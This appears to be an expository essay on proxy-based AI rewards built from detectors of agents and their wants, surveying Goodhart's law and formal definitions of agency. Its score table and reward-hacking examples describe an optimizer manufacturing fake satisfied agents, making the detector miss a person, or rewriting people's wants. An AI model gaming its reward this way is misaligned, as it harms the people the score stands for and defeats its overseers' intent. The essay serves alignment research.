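# What goes wrong when a powerful AI is rewarded by a detector of agents and their wants

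## Rewarding an AI by a detector of agents and wants

In artificial intelligence research, an agent is a system that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. People are agents, and on many accounts, dogs, companies and chess programs are too. A moral patient, or patient, is a being whose interests matter for its own sake. Philosophers dispute whether every agent is a patient. A chess program picks moves that lead towards a win, but few people think switching it off wrongs it.

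Several proposals for a powerful and benevolent AI depend on an instrument that would detect agents and what they want. Its first part, the agency detector, takes a description of a physical region or system and outputs a list of the agents in it, possibly with a weight for each. Its second part, the wants detector, outputs what each detected agent wants, roughly the outcomes the agent would act towards if it could, and how far the world satisfies those wants. The AI's designers combine the two outputs into one number, the score, and reward the AI for raising it. This makes the AI an optimizer, a system that searches for actions that raise a given score. Nobody has built such a detector for the physical world, so the reasons to expect trouble come from mathematical results, thought experiments and experiments with simpler measures.

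The score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. For example, parents can learn a good deal about a school's teaching from its exam pass rate, as long as nobody's job depends on it. If the government starts paying schools by pass rate, a head teacher can raise the rate by improving the lessons, but also by drilling pupils on old questions or entering only those who are sure to pass. The rate goes up either way, so parents learn less from it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimizes it.

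Careful design cannot entirely remove the gap between the exam and what it is meant to measure. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that people have to build a proxy with limited time and resources, so a standardized test has only so many questions and cannot record how the pupils fare twenty years later. People also choose proxies partly for convenience. *Building less-flawed metrics* gives the example of the h-index, a measure of a scientist's contribution that its inventor recommended as easy to compute from a citation database, and observes that what is easy to measure is rarely what is important.

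### Why anyone would want such a detector

An AI meant to serve every being that matters must first identify those beings. Lists supplied by its designers, such as "all humans", have a poor record. *In the Name of All That Needs Saving*, an essay on who should have a say in a future that one AI controls, notes that people long reserved the label "human" for their own tribe. Genetics doesn't settle who counts either, since a self-sustaining cluster of cells can carry human DNA without anyone considering it a person. The essay recommends asking whose agency matters rather than who resembles us.

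The most literal request for a detector comes from a contributor to an online forum on AI alignment, who addressed it to future language models. The contributor wants a mechanism that somebody could build, switch on and leave alone. It would scan a chunk of matter within minutes, without harming anything in it, and report the matter's causal structure (which parts influence which), the patients and the agency in it, and two kinds of want. Local wants are what the system would act towards if nothing impaired it. Global wants are what it would act towards if it were fully rational according to its own process of growth, though the contributor doubts that anyone can extrapolate these exactly. The contributor also asks for machine-checkable proofs that the mechanism represents all this correctly, and for trials in simulated worlds such as Conway's Game of Life before any trial on real matter.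 The mechanism is meant to let both humans and AIs get what they want in the presence of arbitrarily stronger AIs. The same contributor has warned that a superintelligence seeking agency for others might produce mere pictures of agency instead.

The essay arrives at the same need through ethics. It contrasts a despotic AI, which takes over the universe and makes it satisfy the AI's own desires, with a cosmopolitan one, which makes it satisfy the desires of everything that ought to have some steering power, including beings the AI dislikes or will never meet. Its author thinks patienthood comes in degrees but doesn't know on which scale. In one example, Alice cares about a human ten times as much as about a chicken, while Bob cares about both equally. If the universe contains two humans and two chickens, Alice's AI gives each human 10/22 of the steering power and each chicken 1/22, and Bob's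 AI gives all four an equal quarter.

The author acknowledges that finding the beneficiaries is the weak point. A mind with no means of affecting the world would deserve help, but it is unclear how anyone would know that it exists, let alone what it wants. Counting everything that replicates itself would be fairly easy to handle mathematically, but the author warns against choosing a criterion for its mathematical convenience, which would repeat the h-index mistake. Counting whatever suffers when it has no say seems closer to what people mean by a patient, but it is harder to formalize.

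Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, tries to do without most of the wants detector. Empowerment is a being's capacity to influence its future, and the usual measure of it is

$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S'),$$

where $A$ is the being's sequence of actions, $S'$ is the state of the world afterwards, and $I$ is the number of bits of information that the one carries about the other. The maximum runs over all ways of choosing the actions. A prisoner whose every action leads back to the same cell has zero bits, and somebody who can reliably bring about any one of eight different situations has three. Knowledge, health, wealth and influence help with nearly any long-term goal, so Cannell argues that an AI which maximizes the empowerment of others will serve them without a detailed model of their values.

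In a comment on the essay, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes objected that such an AI would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them, and might prefer a brainwashed, power-hungry version of a person to the original. Cannell replied that an AI more capable than humans would find it more effective to create the wealth itself, and that learned human values could cover the short term. This seems to give people's characters little protection, because it depends on creating wealth being more effective than changing people. Byrnes also said he had no idea how one would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle, and took this as a sign that the everyday concept of empowerment does not apply far beyond humans helping humans.

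The proposal also relies on the agency detector to determine what the AI empowers. Cannell says the AI may empower animals, aliens or the Earth itself, depending on how broadly it recognizes agency. He accepts that an AI with a narrow list of humans to empower might try to end human reproduction, and says this also depends on how the AI defines and recognizes agents.

Later work on empowerment has mostly avoided this question because the designers specify whom the AI should empower. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a writing and coding assistant that fills in the predictable stretches of text so that its user can focus on the decisions that matter. The assistant has only one user, so it doesn't need to detect whom to help. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a measure of power for a whole population, based on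 how many possible goals each person could attain. They take the set of humans as given, but concede that the question of who counts as human is likely to arise in very large settings.

### A schematic score

These proposals differ in what they measure, but for the purpose of seeing what can go wrong one formula will stand in for all of them:

$$S = \sum_{i \in D} w_i \, s_i .$$

Here $D$ is the set of agents that the detector reports, $w_i$ is the weight of agent $i$, and $s_i$ is how fully the world meets the wants that the detector ascribes to that agent. Alice and Bob disagree about $w_i$. Under Cannell's proposal, $s_i$ would be the agent's empowerment.

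Suppose three real people, Ann, Ben and Cora, each have weight 1, and $s_i$ ranges from −1 (wholly thwarted) to 1 (wholly satisfied). Ann and Ben each have 0.5 and Cora has −0.2, so the score is 0.8. These invented numbers only illustrate the arithmetic.

| What the optimizer does | Terms in the sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Gives Cora what she wants, up to the level of the others | 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 | 1.5 |
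| Builds a trivial device that registers as a fully satisfied agent | 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2 + 1 | 1.8 |
| Causes the detector to lose Cora | 0.5 + 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Changes Cora's wants to fit her situation | 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 | 2.0 |
| Triples the weight that the detector assigns to Ann | 3 × 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2 | 1.8 |

The second row is the only one in which anybody gets something they wanted at the start. It also has the lowest maximum score of any row that adds something or helps someone. With three people and fixed weights, honest help cannot raise the score above 3, while adding a thousand trivial devices raises it to 1,000.8 without changing Cora's situation.

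Neither rescaling the terms nor averaging them fixes this. Losing Cora raises the plain sum because her term is negative. If terms ran from 0 to 1, deleting one would never raise the total, but a being in misery would add a little, and a new device would still add a full point. Taking the average instead of the sum caps the score at 1, but the average still rises from about 0.27 to 0.5 when Cora vanishes, and comes close to 1 when the thousand devices arrive.

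The formula that Heitzig and Potham derive for combining people's power at one moment tilts the other way:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where $I_h$ is person $h$'s power in bits and $\xi$ sets how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. Every additional person with finite power lowers $P$. With $\xi = 1$ and two people who have one bit each, $P$ is 0, and with only one of them it is 1. This does no harm while the set of people is fixed in advance, as it is in their paper. If a detector supplied the set, fakes would stop paying and an optimizer would gain by making the detector overlook people.

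The number of terms in the sum is unsettled even before anyone interferes. The cosmopolitan essay notes that each of a person's cells is a replicator, and Cannell treats the two hemispheres of a brain and a corporation as agents at different levels of one hierarchy. A human body might therefore enter the sum once, twice or many billions of times, depending on what the detector counts as one agent.

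Researchers can already study what happens to a being that is given zero weight. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to help one user in small grid-shaped worlds where a bystander was pursuing its own goals. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant capability and tried two objectives: maximizing the user's empowerment, and inferring the user's goal and acting on it. Depending on the objective and capability level, the assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant would have in 27% to 96% of layouts. The 96% result came from a goal-inferring assistant that could freeze the bystander for three steps. The researchers suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as noise. In one layout, the bystander started boxed into a corner, and the assistant left it there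 because the user never needed that corner.

Yang and colleagues also gave the bystander the same weight as the user in the sum. Among 106 layouts in which the user-only assistant had done harm, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the others, but it left the user significantly worse off. They add that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritize. These are toy worlds, and the experimenters chose to give the bystander zero weight, whereas a detector would do so by mistake. But an optimizer has the same incentives in both cases, so the result is a fair picture of what could happen to a patient the detector missed.

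### Observing with a detector and optimizing against it

Suppose someone did build a detector that, in tests, agreed with careful human judges on nearly every animal, plant, machine and rock. A biologist could trust it to take a census of a forest. Its errors would stay rare because the forest doesn't change in response to the detector's readings.

A detector that is accurate enough for a biologist can fail when it is used to reward an optimizer. For the biologist, "accurate" means that the detector is rarely wrong about the things one ordinarily meets. An optimizer can make new things, and it makes whatever scores highest. Suppose one arrangement of matter in a billion makes the detector wrongly report a blissful agent. The biologist will probably never come across it, but the optimizer needs to find it only once and can then manufacture copies.

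*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) isolates the effect in a small calculation. A text generator has three possible outputs. It produces two of them 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious feature. Over the generator's ordinary output, the reward correlates positively with acceptability, so anyone checking it on samples would approve it. But the third output has the highest reward, mainly because of the spurious feature. Training that favours high-reward outputs therefore shifts probability onto it, even though the reward function stays the same.

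The same thing happens in real training runs. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a small experiment that trained a language model for legal reasoning with a reward based on surface features of its answers. After training, the model wrote longer answers with more citations and jargon, and would not commit to a conclusion. Its proxy reward rose on 84 held-out problems without any improvement in correctness. The paper also proves that never committing is the optimal policy when a reward depends only on surface features and carries no penalty for abstaining, so the model was doing what its reward favored.

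The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the general pattern to poor coverage in the evaluator's training data. Strong optimization pushes a model towards outputs that were scarce in that data, where superficial correlates of quality dominate the score. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes the research on Goodhart's law as finding that the gap between proxy and target widens with optimization pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. An AI that sincerely pursued the score would therefore be as prone to this failure as a devious one.

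Cannell considers agency "relatively easy to recognize". He may be right about recognition, which is the biologist's problem. He answers the Goodhart worry by arguing that empowerment is a step toward nearly every long-term goal, so an AI that pursues it hard will stay close to what the beings would have wanted. That argument is about $s_i$ and assumes the AI has already picked out the right beings. It gives no reason to expect $D$ or $w_i$ to remain reliable under the same pressure.

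The damage depends on the proxy's errors and the optimizer's strength. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how optimizing a proxy can stay useful, become useless or do harm, depending on how often the proxy makes very large errors. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its own model, that a sufficiently capable maximizer of a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves, in the same model, that a suitable proxy can still do good if the designers constrain the agent's capabilities enough. Heitzig and Potham expect their measure to miss some aspects of power, so they have their AI maximize only softly, favouring better actions without always taking the best.

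The detected beings, as well as the optimizer, may try to influence the detector's output. *Proxyeconomics* argues that any proxy that mediates competition becomes a target for the competitors, and beings who receive resources according to their detected weight and wants are competitors in this sense. If they knew that an AI was dividing the world's resources this way, they would have a reason to look more numerous or more needy than they are, unlike the biologist's deer.

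## Definitions of agency that could be run on a physical system

An agency detector needs a definition precise enough for a computer to apply. "A system that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others" is too vague to rule out a river, which gets round obstacles on its way to the sea. Most formal attempts to do better start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that people may ascribe beliefs and goals to a thing when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. He called this the intentional stance, in contrast to the physical stance, in which one predicts the thing's behaviour from the laws of physics and what it is made of.

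### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the two stances into rival statistical hypotheses. They assume that somebody has already marked out a system that receives an input $x$ and produces an output $y$ at each time step. A device is a rule that maps past inputs and outputs to the next output. An agent chooses outputs that do well by some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it, and sometimes makes mistakes. The observer starts with a weight $w_d$ for every possible device and a weight $w_u$ for every possible utility function, then calculates how probable each side makes the observed outputs:

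$$M_d = \sum_d w_d \, P(y \mid x, d), \qquad M_g = \sum_u w_u \, P(y \mid x, u).$$

If both hypotheses are equally likely at the outset, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

A falling stone is classified as a device because Newton's laws predict its whole path, whereas "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the path is a parabola. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that picks strong moves without looking ahead. This network is better described as an agent, since "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

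Orseau and colleagues tried the formula on a triangle moving through a small maze with four coloured balloons. The possible goals were the balloons, and the possible devices were rules that set the next move from the last move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle. There were about $10^{14}$ such rules, ignoring randomness. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent hypothesis made its path about 940 times as probable as the device hypothesis did. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the ratio was more than two hundred million to one in favour of the device hypothesis. The formula still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

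The weights strongly affect the result. Suppose the observer considers every computable device, favours short programs and ignores how long they take to run. One of those programs simulates agents, so the agent hypothesis can never beat the device hypothesis by more than a fixed margin, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalising devices for computing time. But this penalty may be so large that everything looks like an agent, so they suggest doubling the penalty on complicated goals to compensate. That is reasonable in a theoretical paper, but in a detector that decides who receives resources, the size of the penalty would be an adjustable setting with large consequences.

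### Testing whether a system would adapt

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves just like something that wants to block it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this case to argue that observing a system's actual behaviour is not enough to tell whether it is an agent. They add that comparing descriptions reveals little when a system has only two possible behaviours, since both are already very short to describe. They define an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. The rock does not qualify, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit does, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

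Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of three squares and tries to go left or right (variable $D$). The floor is icy, so its final position $X$ is the side it intended with probability $p = 0.75$ and the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and on the left otherwise, and $U$ records whether the mouse gets it. A mouse that tries to go right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time.

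Each variable also has a mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of $X$ is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism of $U$ is the location of the cheese, and the mechanism of $D$ is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter changes the mechanisms and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about each change. Kenton and colleagues use two algorithms to get from such experiments to a list of agents. Their first algorithm maps the causal influences:

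1. Hold everything fixed except two variables, vary one of them, and draw an arrow if the other responds. Do this for every pair in both directions, including the mechanisms. In the mouse's world, moving most of the cheese to the left ($q = 0.1$) makes the mouse switch to going left. So does making the ice so slippery that it usually ends up on the wrong side ($p = 0.25$). The decision rule therefore receives an arrow from the cheese's location and another from the ice.
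2. For each arrow between mechanisms, disconnect the variable at its start from everything that variable affects. If the response persists, label the arrow "terminal". Once the mouse's position has no bearing on whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops caring about the ice, so the arrow from the ice gets no label. Getting the cheese affects nothing further in the model, so the arrow from the cheese's location keeps its response and gets the label.
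3. Disconnect the variable at the arrow's end from everything it affects, and remove the label if the response still persists. When the mouse's choice no longer moves it, the location of the cheese ceases to affect its decision rule. The label stays, because the mouse had been responding for the sake of a consequence.

The second algorithm reads the agents off the labelled map:

1. For every terminal arrow, mark the variable at its start as a utility and the variable at its end as a decision. Here $U$ is a utility and $D$ a decision. The mouse's position is neither, since the mouse values it only as a means.
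2. Put decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect into one group, and count each group as one agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this algorithm recovers the right answer under five assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change in the mechanisms, which is unlikely for an animal that is tired, frightened or slow to learn. Another rules out some important cases. If a person and a robot assistant share exactly the same utility, the algorithm merges them into one agent. If somebody can affect their own payoff only by influencing how another agent behaves, the algorithm detects the other agent but misses that person.

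### Measuring degrees of goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) objects that this procedure requires someone to label certain variables as mechanisms, without defining what makes a variable a mechanism. The paper shows that one can draw the mouse's situation with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only when they are included. The paper's own measure needs no such labels and gives a number instead of a yes or no.

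The measure compares two predictions of a system's choices. One comes from a model that is trying to maximize a utility function $U$ with some level of competence, and the other picks every option with equal probability. In the step-by-step decision problems for which they provide algorithms, the formula is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \Big[ \sum_D \Big( \log \pi_\beta(D) - \log \frac{1}{n_D} \Big) \Big],$$

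where $\pi$ is the system's actual behaviour, $\pi_\beta$ is the model's prediction at competence $\beta$ given what the system observes, and $n_D$ is the number of options at decision $D$. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 for its one decision, which is the logarithm of 2. A mouse that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. If the observer doesn't know what the system might want, the measure takes the highest score over a whole class of utility functions.

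The measure also gives a score of 0.69 for cheese-seeking to a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest a minus sign for anything that does worse than chance.

Their small experiments show a risk in using this number as a weight. In a simulated world where the system has to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff, they mixed random moves into a good strategy. When the share of random moves rose from 10% to 50%, the highest score over all the utility functions they considered fell from 26.1 to 2.9, so a clumsy patient would lose most of its weight. They also enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score for the true goal dropped from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying, so a being with modest wants might seem to want hardly anything.

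Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, measures agency as closeness to an ideal agent. The ideal agent balances curiosity, which drives it towards situations that its model of the world predicts badly, with empowerment, which Cannell wanted an AI to maximize for others. To compare a system with this ideal, one finds the reward function that would produce the system's behaviour, finds the one that would produce the ideal agent's, puts both in a standard form and calculates the distance:

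$$M(F, A) = m\big(s(R_F),\, s(R_A)\big),$$

where $R_F$ and $R_A$ are the two reward functions, $s$ standardizes them and $m$ is an ordinary distance.

Kapelko concedes that the definition has rather weak formal grounds. It is also presumably missing a minus sign, because as printed the ideal agent minimizes a sum that includes its empowerment, while the text has the agent maximizing empowerment. A bigger problem for a detector is that the comparison requires $R_F$, the system's reward function, so someone would have to work out what the system wants before finding out whether it is an agent. A person who wants a quiet life among familiar things would also end up far from the ideal, and it is hard to see why that should make them less of an agent.

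### Finding the programs that the universe is running

Another approach looks for agents among programs instead of regions of space. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (late 2021), Kosoy and Appel developed a theory whose hypotheses describe both the physical world and the results of computations. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the universe runs. The universe counts as running a program if the physical world would have been different had the program's output been different.

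This test fails with ordinary probabilities. Anyone who knows that 2 + 2 is 4 can't give a sensible probability to worlds in which the answer is 5, and the theory then roughly implies that every program is always running. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses avoid this by leaving some questions open instead of assigning them probabilities. One can then ask whether the world depends on the program's output.

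Once the theory has identified a running program, Kosoy scores how intelligently it pursues a given utility function. The score depends on the chance that a random policy would do at least as well by that function. If only one random policy in 1,024 would, the program scores ten bits, and if half would, it scores one. Almost any program scores highly on some contrived utility function, so the search for a program's utility function also has to favour simple functions. Kosoy designed this score for a protocol by which an AI would identify and assist people.

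The original theory requires monotonicity, which roughly means that an agent's preferences can never treat running an additional computation as bad. Many people would object to a computer running a detailed simulation of somebody in agony, but the theory has no straightforward way to represent that preference, so a wants detector built on it could miss it. Kosoy, reviewing *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year later, called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and said that every known solution meant accepting something philosophically strange. Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents new definitions that remove the requirement.

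### Four test cases

A thermostat, a paralysed person, a firm and a chess program in a sealed box are useful test cases because most people have a view about whether each is an agent. The person can hear and think but cannot move, speak or blink, and the chess program plays against itself on a computer with no outside connection. Orseau and colleagues discuss thermostats and game-playing programs, and Kenton and colleagues discuss thermostats, firms and trained programs. The other verdicts in the table come from applying the definitions to cases their inventors did not test.

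| | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MacDermott and colleagues | Kosoy's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Borderline | Not an agent, unless the system includes its designers | High, and rising with every reading | Very low |
| Paralysed person | Device | Agent, if the model includes brain activity | Zero for anything outside the body | Possibly zero |
| Firm | Agent | Agent | High for profit | High, if one program captures the firm |
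| Boxed chess program | Agent | Depends on how it works | High for winning, zero for the outside world | High |

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case between an agent and a mere device, because the rule "if it's cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, an existing thermostat isn't an agent, because it would behave as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, since its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring.

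MacDermott and colleagues' measure sums over decisions. A thermostat that chooses correctly between on and off once a minute would score 0.69 each time, or nearly 1,000 in a day, while a chess program with 30 options per move cannot score more than about 136 in a game of 40 moves. MacDermott and colleagues describe the measure as the amount of evidence that behaviour is goal-directed, and a day of readings is a lot of evidence, so the thermostat's high score isn't a flaw. It would be absurd, though, as a measure of how much the thermostat matters. Kosoy's score looks more sensible here. A thermostat that distinguishes only "cold" from "warm" has four possible rules, so a rule drawn at random matches it one time in four, which gives a score of two bits.

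The paralysed person is the most troubling case. "It does nothing" is a short mechanical rule that predicts the person's movements perfectly, so judged by those movements they are a device. MacDermott and colleagues prove that nothing can be goal-directed towards an outcome it cannot affect, so the person scores zero for everything outside their own body. Kosoy's score probably has the same problem. The person's brain is certainly running something, but no policy does better than any other if none can affect the outcome. The essay on cosmopolitan AI raises the concern that nobody would know about a mind with no means of affecting the world, and these definitions would miss such a mind.

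Kenton and colleagues' definition handles this case best because it depends on what would happen under different conditions. An experimenter could connect the person's brain activity to a cursor, and the person would presumably learn to steer it towards what they wanted. But the detector would have to include brain activity among its variables and the connection to the cursor among its interventions. If it recorded only limb movements, it would fail to detect the person.

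All four definitions handle the firm fairly easily. "It wants to make money" is a far shorter way to predict the firm's prices than an account of every employee, and the firm adapts when its customers change. The firm can also be spread over many people and computers and still count under infra-Bayesian physicalism, which requires only that the universe run the computation somewhere, in some way. But the employees are agents too, and none of these definitions settles whether the score should include a term for the firm in addition to theirs.

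Sealing a chess program in a box does not change how well "it wants to win" predicts its moves. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a network that has finished training is generally not an agent, because it would keep playing the same moves even if they began to have different effects. The training process that produced the network is an agent. So is a program that works out its moves from a description of the rules, because it would adapt to new rules.

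Three of the four definitions would therefore rank the chess program above the paralysed person, and the fourth might. An AI scored with such a detector could arrange easy wins for the program and ignore the person. Kenton and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues wanted to find AI systems that might be dangerous because they pursue goals, so they could safely overlook a system that cannot affect anything. A detector meant to find everyone who needs help must not overlook people who cannot act for themselves, since they are often the ones who need it most.

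### Who chooses the variables

Each definition requires a person to make a choice before the calculation begins. Orseau and colleagues need a system with known inputs and outputs, and the other causal definitions need a list of variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on that list. If the modeller leaves out whether the mouse gets the cheese, their algorithms label the mouse's position as its utility, and the mouse appears to want to stand in a particular square. The choice of variables can also change the number of agents. One common type of learning program has a part that chooses actions and a part that estimates how good they are. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed model of this program but only one in a coarser model, which they consider equally accurate.

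MacDermott and colleagues' measure varies even more widely. If the list of outcomes includes the system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, since some utility function rewards doing exactly what it does. If the list leaves out what the system cares about, the score may be misleadingly low. They advise treating the score as evidence from a particular set of variables, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't mean a lack of goal-directedness.

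Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that the experimenter knows how to measure and change. Each variable's possible values should cover every outcome without overlapping, and no variable's value should rule out another's by definition. This advice helps a researcher who has already identified the relevant objects, such as a mouse and some cheese, but a detector given a cubic metre of unlabelled matter would first have to identify them itself.

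One could object that this makes the definitions circular, because whoever sets up the calculation seems to have picked out the agent already. Calculating what a system would do at random requires knowing its options, which depend on where the system ends and the world begins. A person's options, for example, depend on whether their wheelchair or phone counts as part of them or part of their surroundings. The experiments in *Discovering Agents* also require the mouse to learn about each change, and one has to know a good deal about a creature to be sure it has noticed something.

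A computer could try every possible choice of decision and outcome variables and keep those that score well. MacDermott and colleagues treat these variables as hypotheses, so their mathematics allows this search. But 100 variables allow about $5 \times 10^{47}$ ways of assigning each one to the decisions, the outcomes or neither. Among so many candidates, some will look goal-directed by chance, and many of the genuine ones will overlap, as a hand, an arm and a person do. Searching over programs avoids drawing boundaries in space but still requires choosing which random policies to compare them with. These definitions therefore leave much of the detecting to whoever supplies the candidates, though this doesn't show that they are circular in principle.

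### Whether agency lies in the observer's description

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement shows only how well a modelling framework fits a system. Dennett's approach allows several interpretations of the same behaviour to be equally valid if each predicts successfully in its own context, so a researcher who adopts it gives up the idea that there is one correct interpretation.

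Rajcic and Søgaard support this with variations on the mouse example. In one, the maze contains no cheese, so every path is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, and searching looks the same as wandering at random. This mouse scores zero on MacDermott and colleagues' measure, but Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score any mouse could get there, so every behaviour is as goal-directed as every other. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it goes. Whether the mouse's choices affect the outcome then depends on whether the modeller counts different routes as different states. These cases seem less damaging than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. They show that some situations provide no evidence about what a mouse wants, and a researcher can respond by testing the mouse in a maze that contains cheese.

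Their example of two mice is harder to dismiss. If both mice want the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse has to work out which. Methods for solving such problems exist, but the computation they need grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A real detector would face billions of beings who respond to one another, so its designers would have to simplify, and their simplifications would affect which goals it attributed to whom. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that failing to measure something does not show that it is absent.

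Looking inside a system may not remove the dependence on an observer. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because very different settings can implement the same goal. This is weak evidence about agents, because the networks only sorted points into two groups and, as the paper acknowledges, the failure may reflect the kinds of classifier used. Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that part of a goal can lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may be aware only of looking for something yellow, and this is a search for cheese only because of a fact about the mouse's surroundings.

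Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this, since they describe their probability as subjective and dependent on the observer's background knowledge. One of their trials shows how strong this dependence can be. The triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to another. An observer who allowed for changes of goal found it overwhelmingly likely to be an agent, while to one who assumed a single fixed goal, it looked much more like a device.

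A better reply is that dependence on a frame of reference doesn't make something a matter of opinion. The speed of a train depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but it is still a fact that two people can check. Similarly, two experimenters who agree on the variables and the interventions will agree on whether the mouse adapts. The comparison is imperfect because none of these definitions comes with a rule for converting a list of agents from one frame to another, while physicists have exact rules for converting speeds.

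Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to using such measures as practical tools, provided users are open about their assumptions and keep to suitable settings. They would prefer to watch how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. Those simulations could help a company decide whether an AI is safe to release, but they don't produce a list of who is to receive what. An AI rewarded by a detector needs such a list, so its designers would have to pick one set of variables and one set of starting weights. Whether the paralysed person is on the list would depend on that choice, although their interests are the same under any description.

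## Working out what a detected agent wants

Even if the agency detector lists the paralysed person, the AI still has to find out what they want. No instrument can measure wants directly, so a wants detector has to infer them from what the agent does or how it is built, usually by finding the utility function that best explains the evidence.

### Oesterheld's formula

*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) gives a formula for preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy everyone's preferences as fully as possible. Economists had already expressed this view mathematically, but they assumed a given list of agents and their utility functions. Oesterheld's formula is meant to start from physics alone, so it must also identify the agents and their utility functions.

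His world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that are each in one of a few states, with a fixed rule that computes all the cells' next states from their present ones. Conway's Game of Life is an example. An agent is a structure $x$, a pattern of states on some finite set of cells at time step $i$. A history $h$ is the complete sequence of states the world goes through. A utility function $u$ assigns a number to a whole history, so a structure can have preferences about distant places or about what happens after it is gone.

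Oesterheld begins by imagining an encounter with a very odd organism. One would put it in different surroundings and see what it tends to bring about, but ignore anything that happens anyway. Entropy (roughly, disorder) increases almost everywhere, so an increase near the organism is no sign that it wants disorder. To make this precise, he treats the structure as if somebody had chosen it for a purpose, and uses Bayes' theorem to ask which purpose:

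$$P(u \mid x_i) = \frac{P(x_i \mid u)\, P(u)}{P(x_i)}.$$

Here $P(x_i \mid u)$ is the probability that a roughly rational chooser trying to maximize $u$ would pick this structure, and the prior $P(u)$ is how plausible the goal is before anyone looks at the structure. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one. If many other structures would serve $u$ equally well, the chooser is unlikely to pick this one, which is how the formula discounts entropy.

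The value of a history is then a sum over times, structures and utility functions:

$$W(h) = \sum_i \sum_{x_i} \sum_u P(u \mid x_i)\, u(h).$$

This formula counts every structure, including a person, the person's left hand, and the hand together with part of a table, because it has no separate agency detector. Oesterheld expects the formula to give meaningless structures a high probability only for utility functions that rate all histories the same, which don't affect any decision.

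The prior can change which goal an observer infers from the same structure. Suppose a structure keeps one corner of the grid empty, and only two goals are possible. The first is to keep the corner empty. Ten structures would do this equally well, so a chooser with this goal picks this one with probability 0.1. The second is to keep the corner empty and surround it with one exact pattern. Only this structure does that, so a chooser with this goal picks it with probability 1. Oesterheld suggests a prior that favours goals with short descriptions, in which each extra bit halves the probability. If the first goal takes 5 bits to describe and the second takes 10, the first has a 76% probability once the structure is observed. If the observer's programming language describes both in the same number of bits, the second has a 91% probability.

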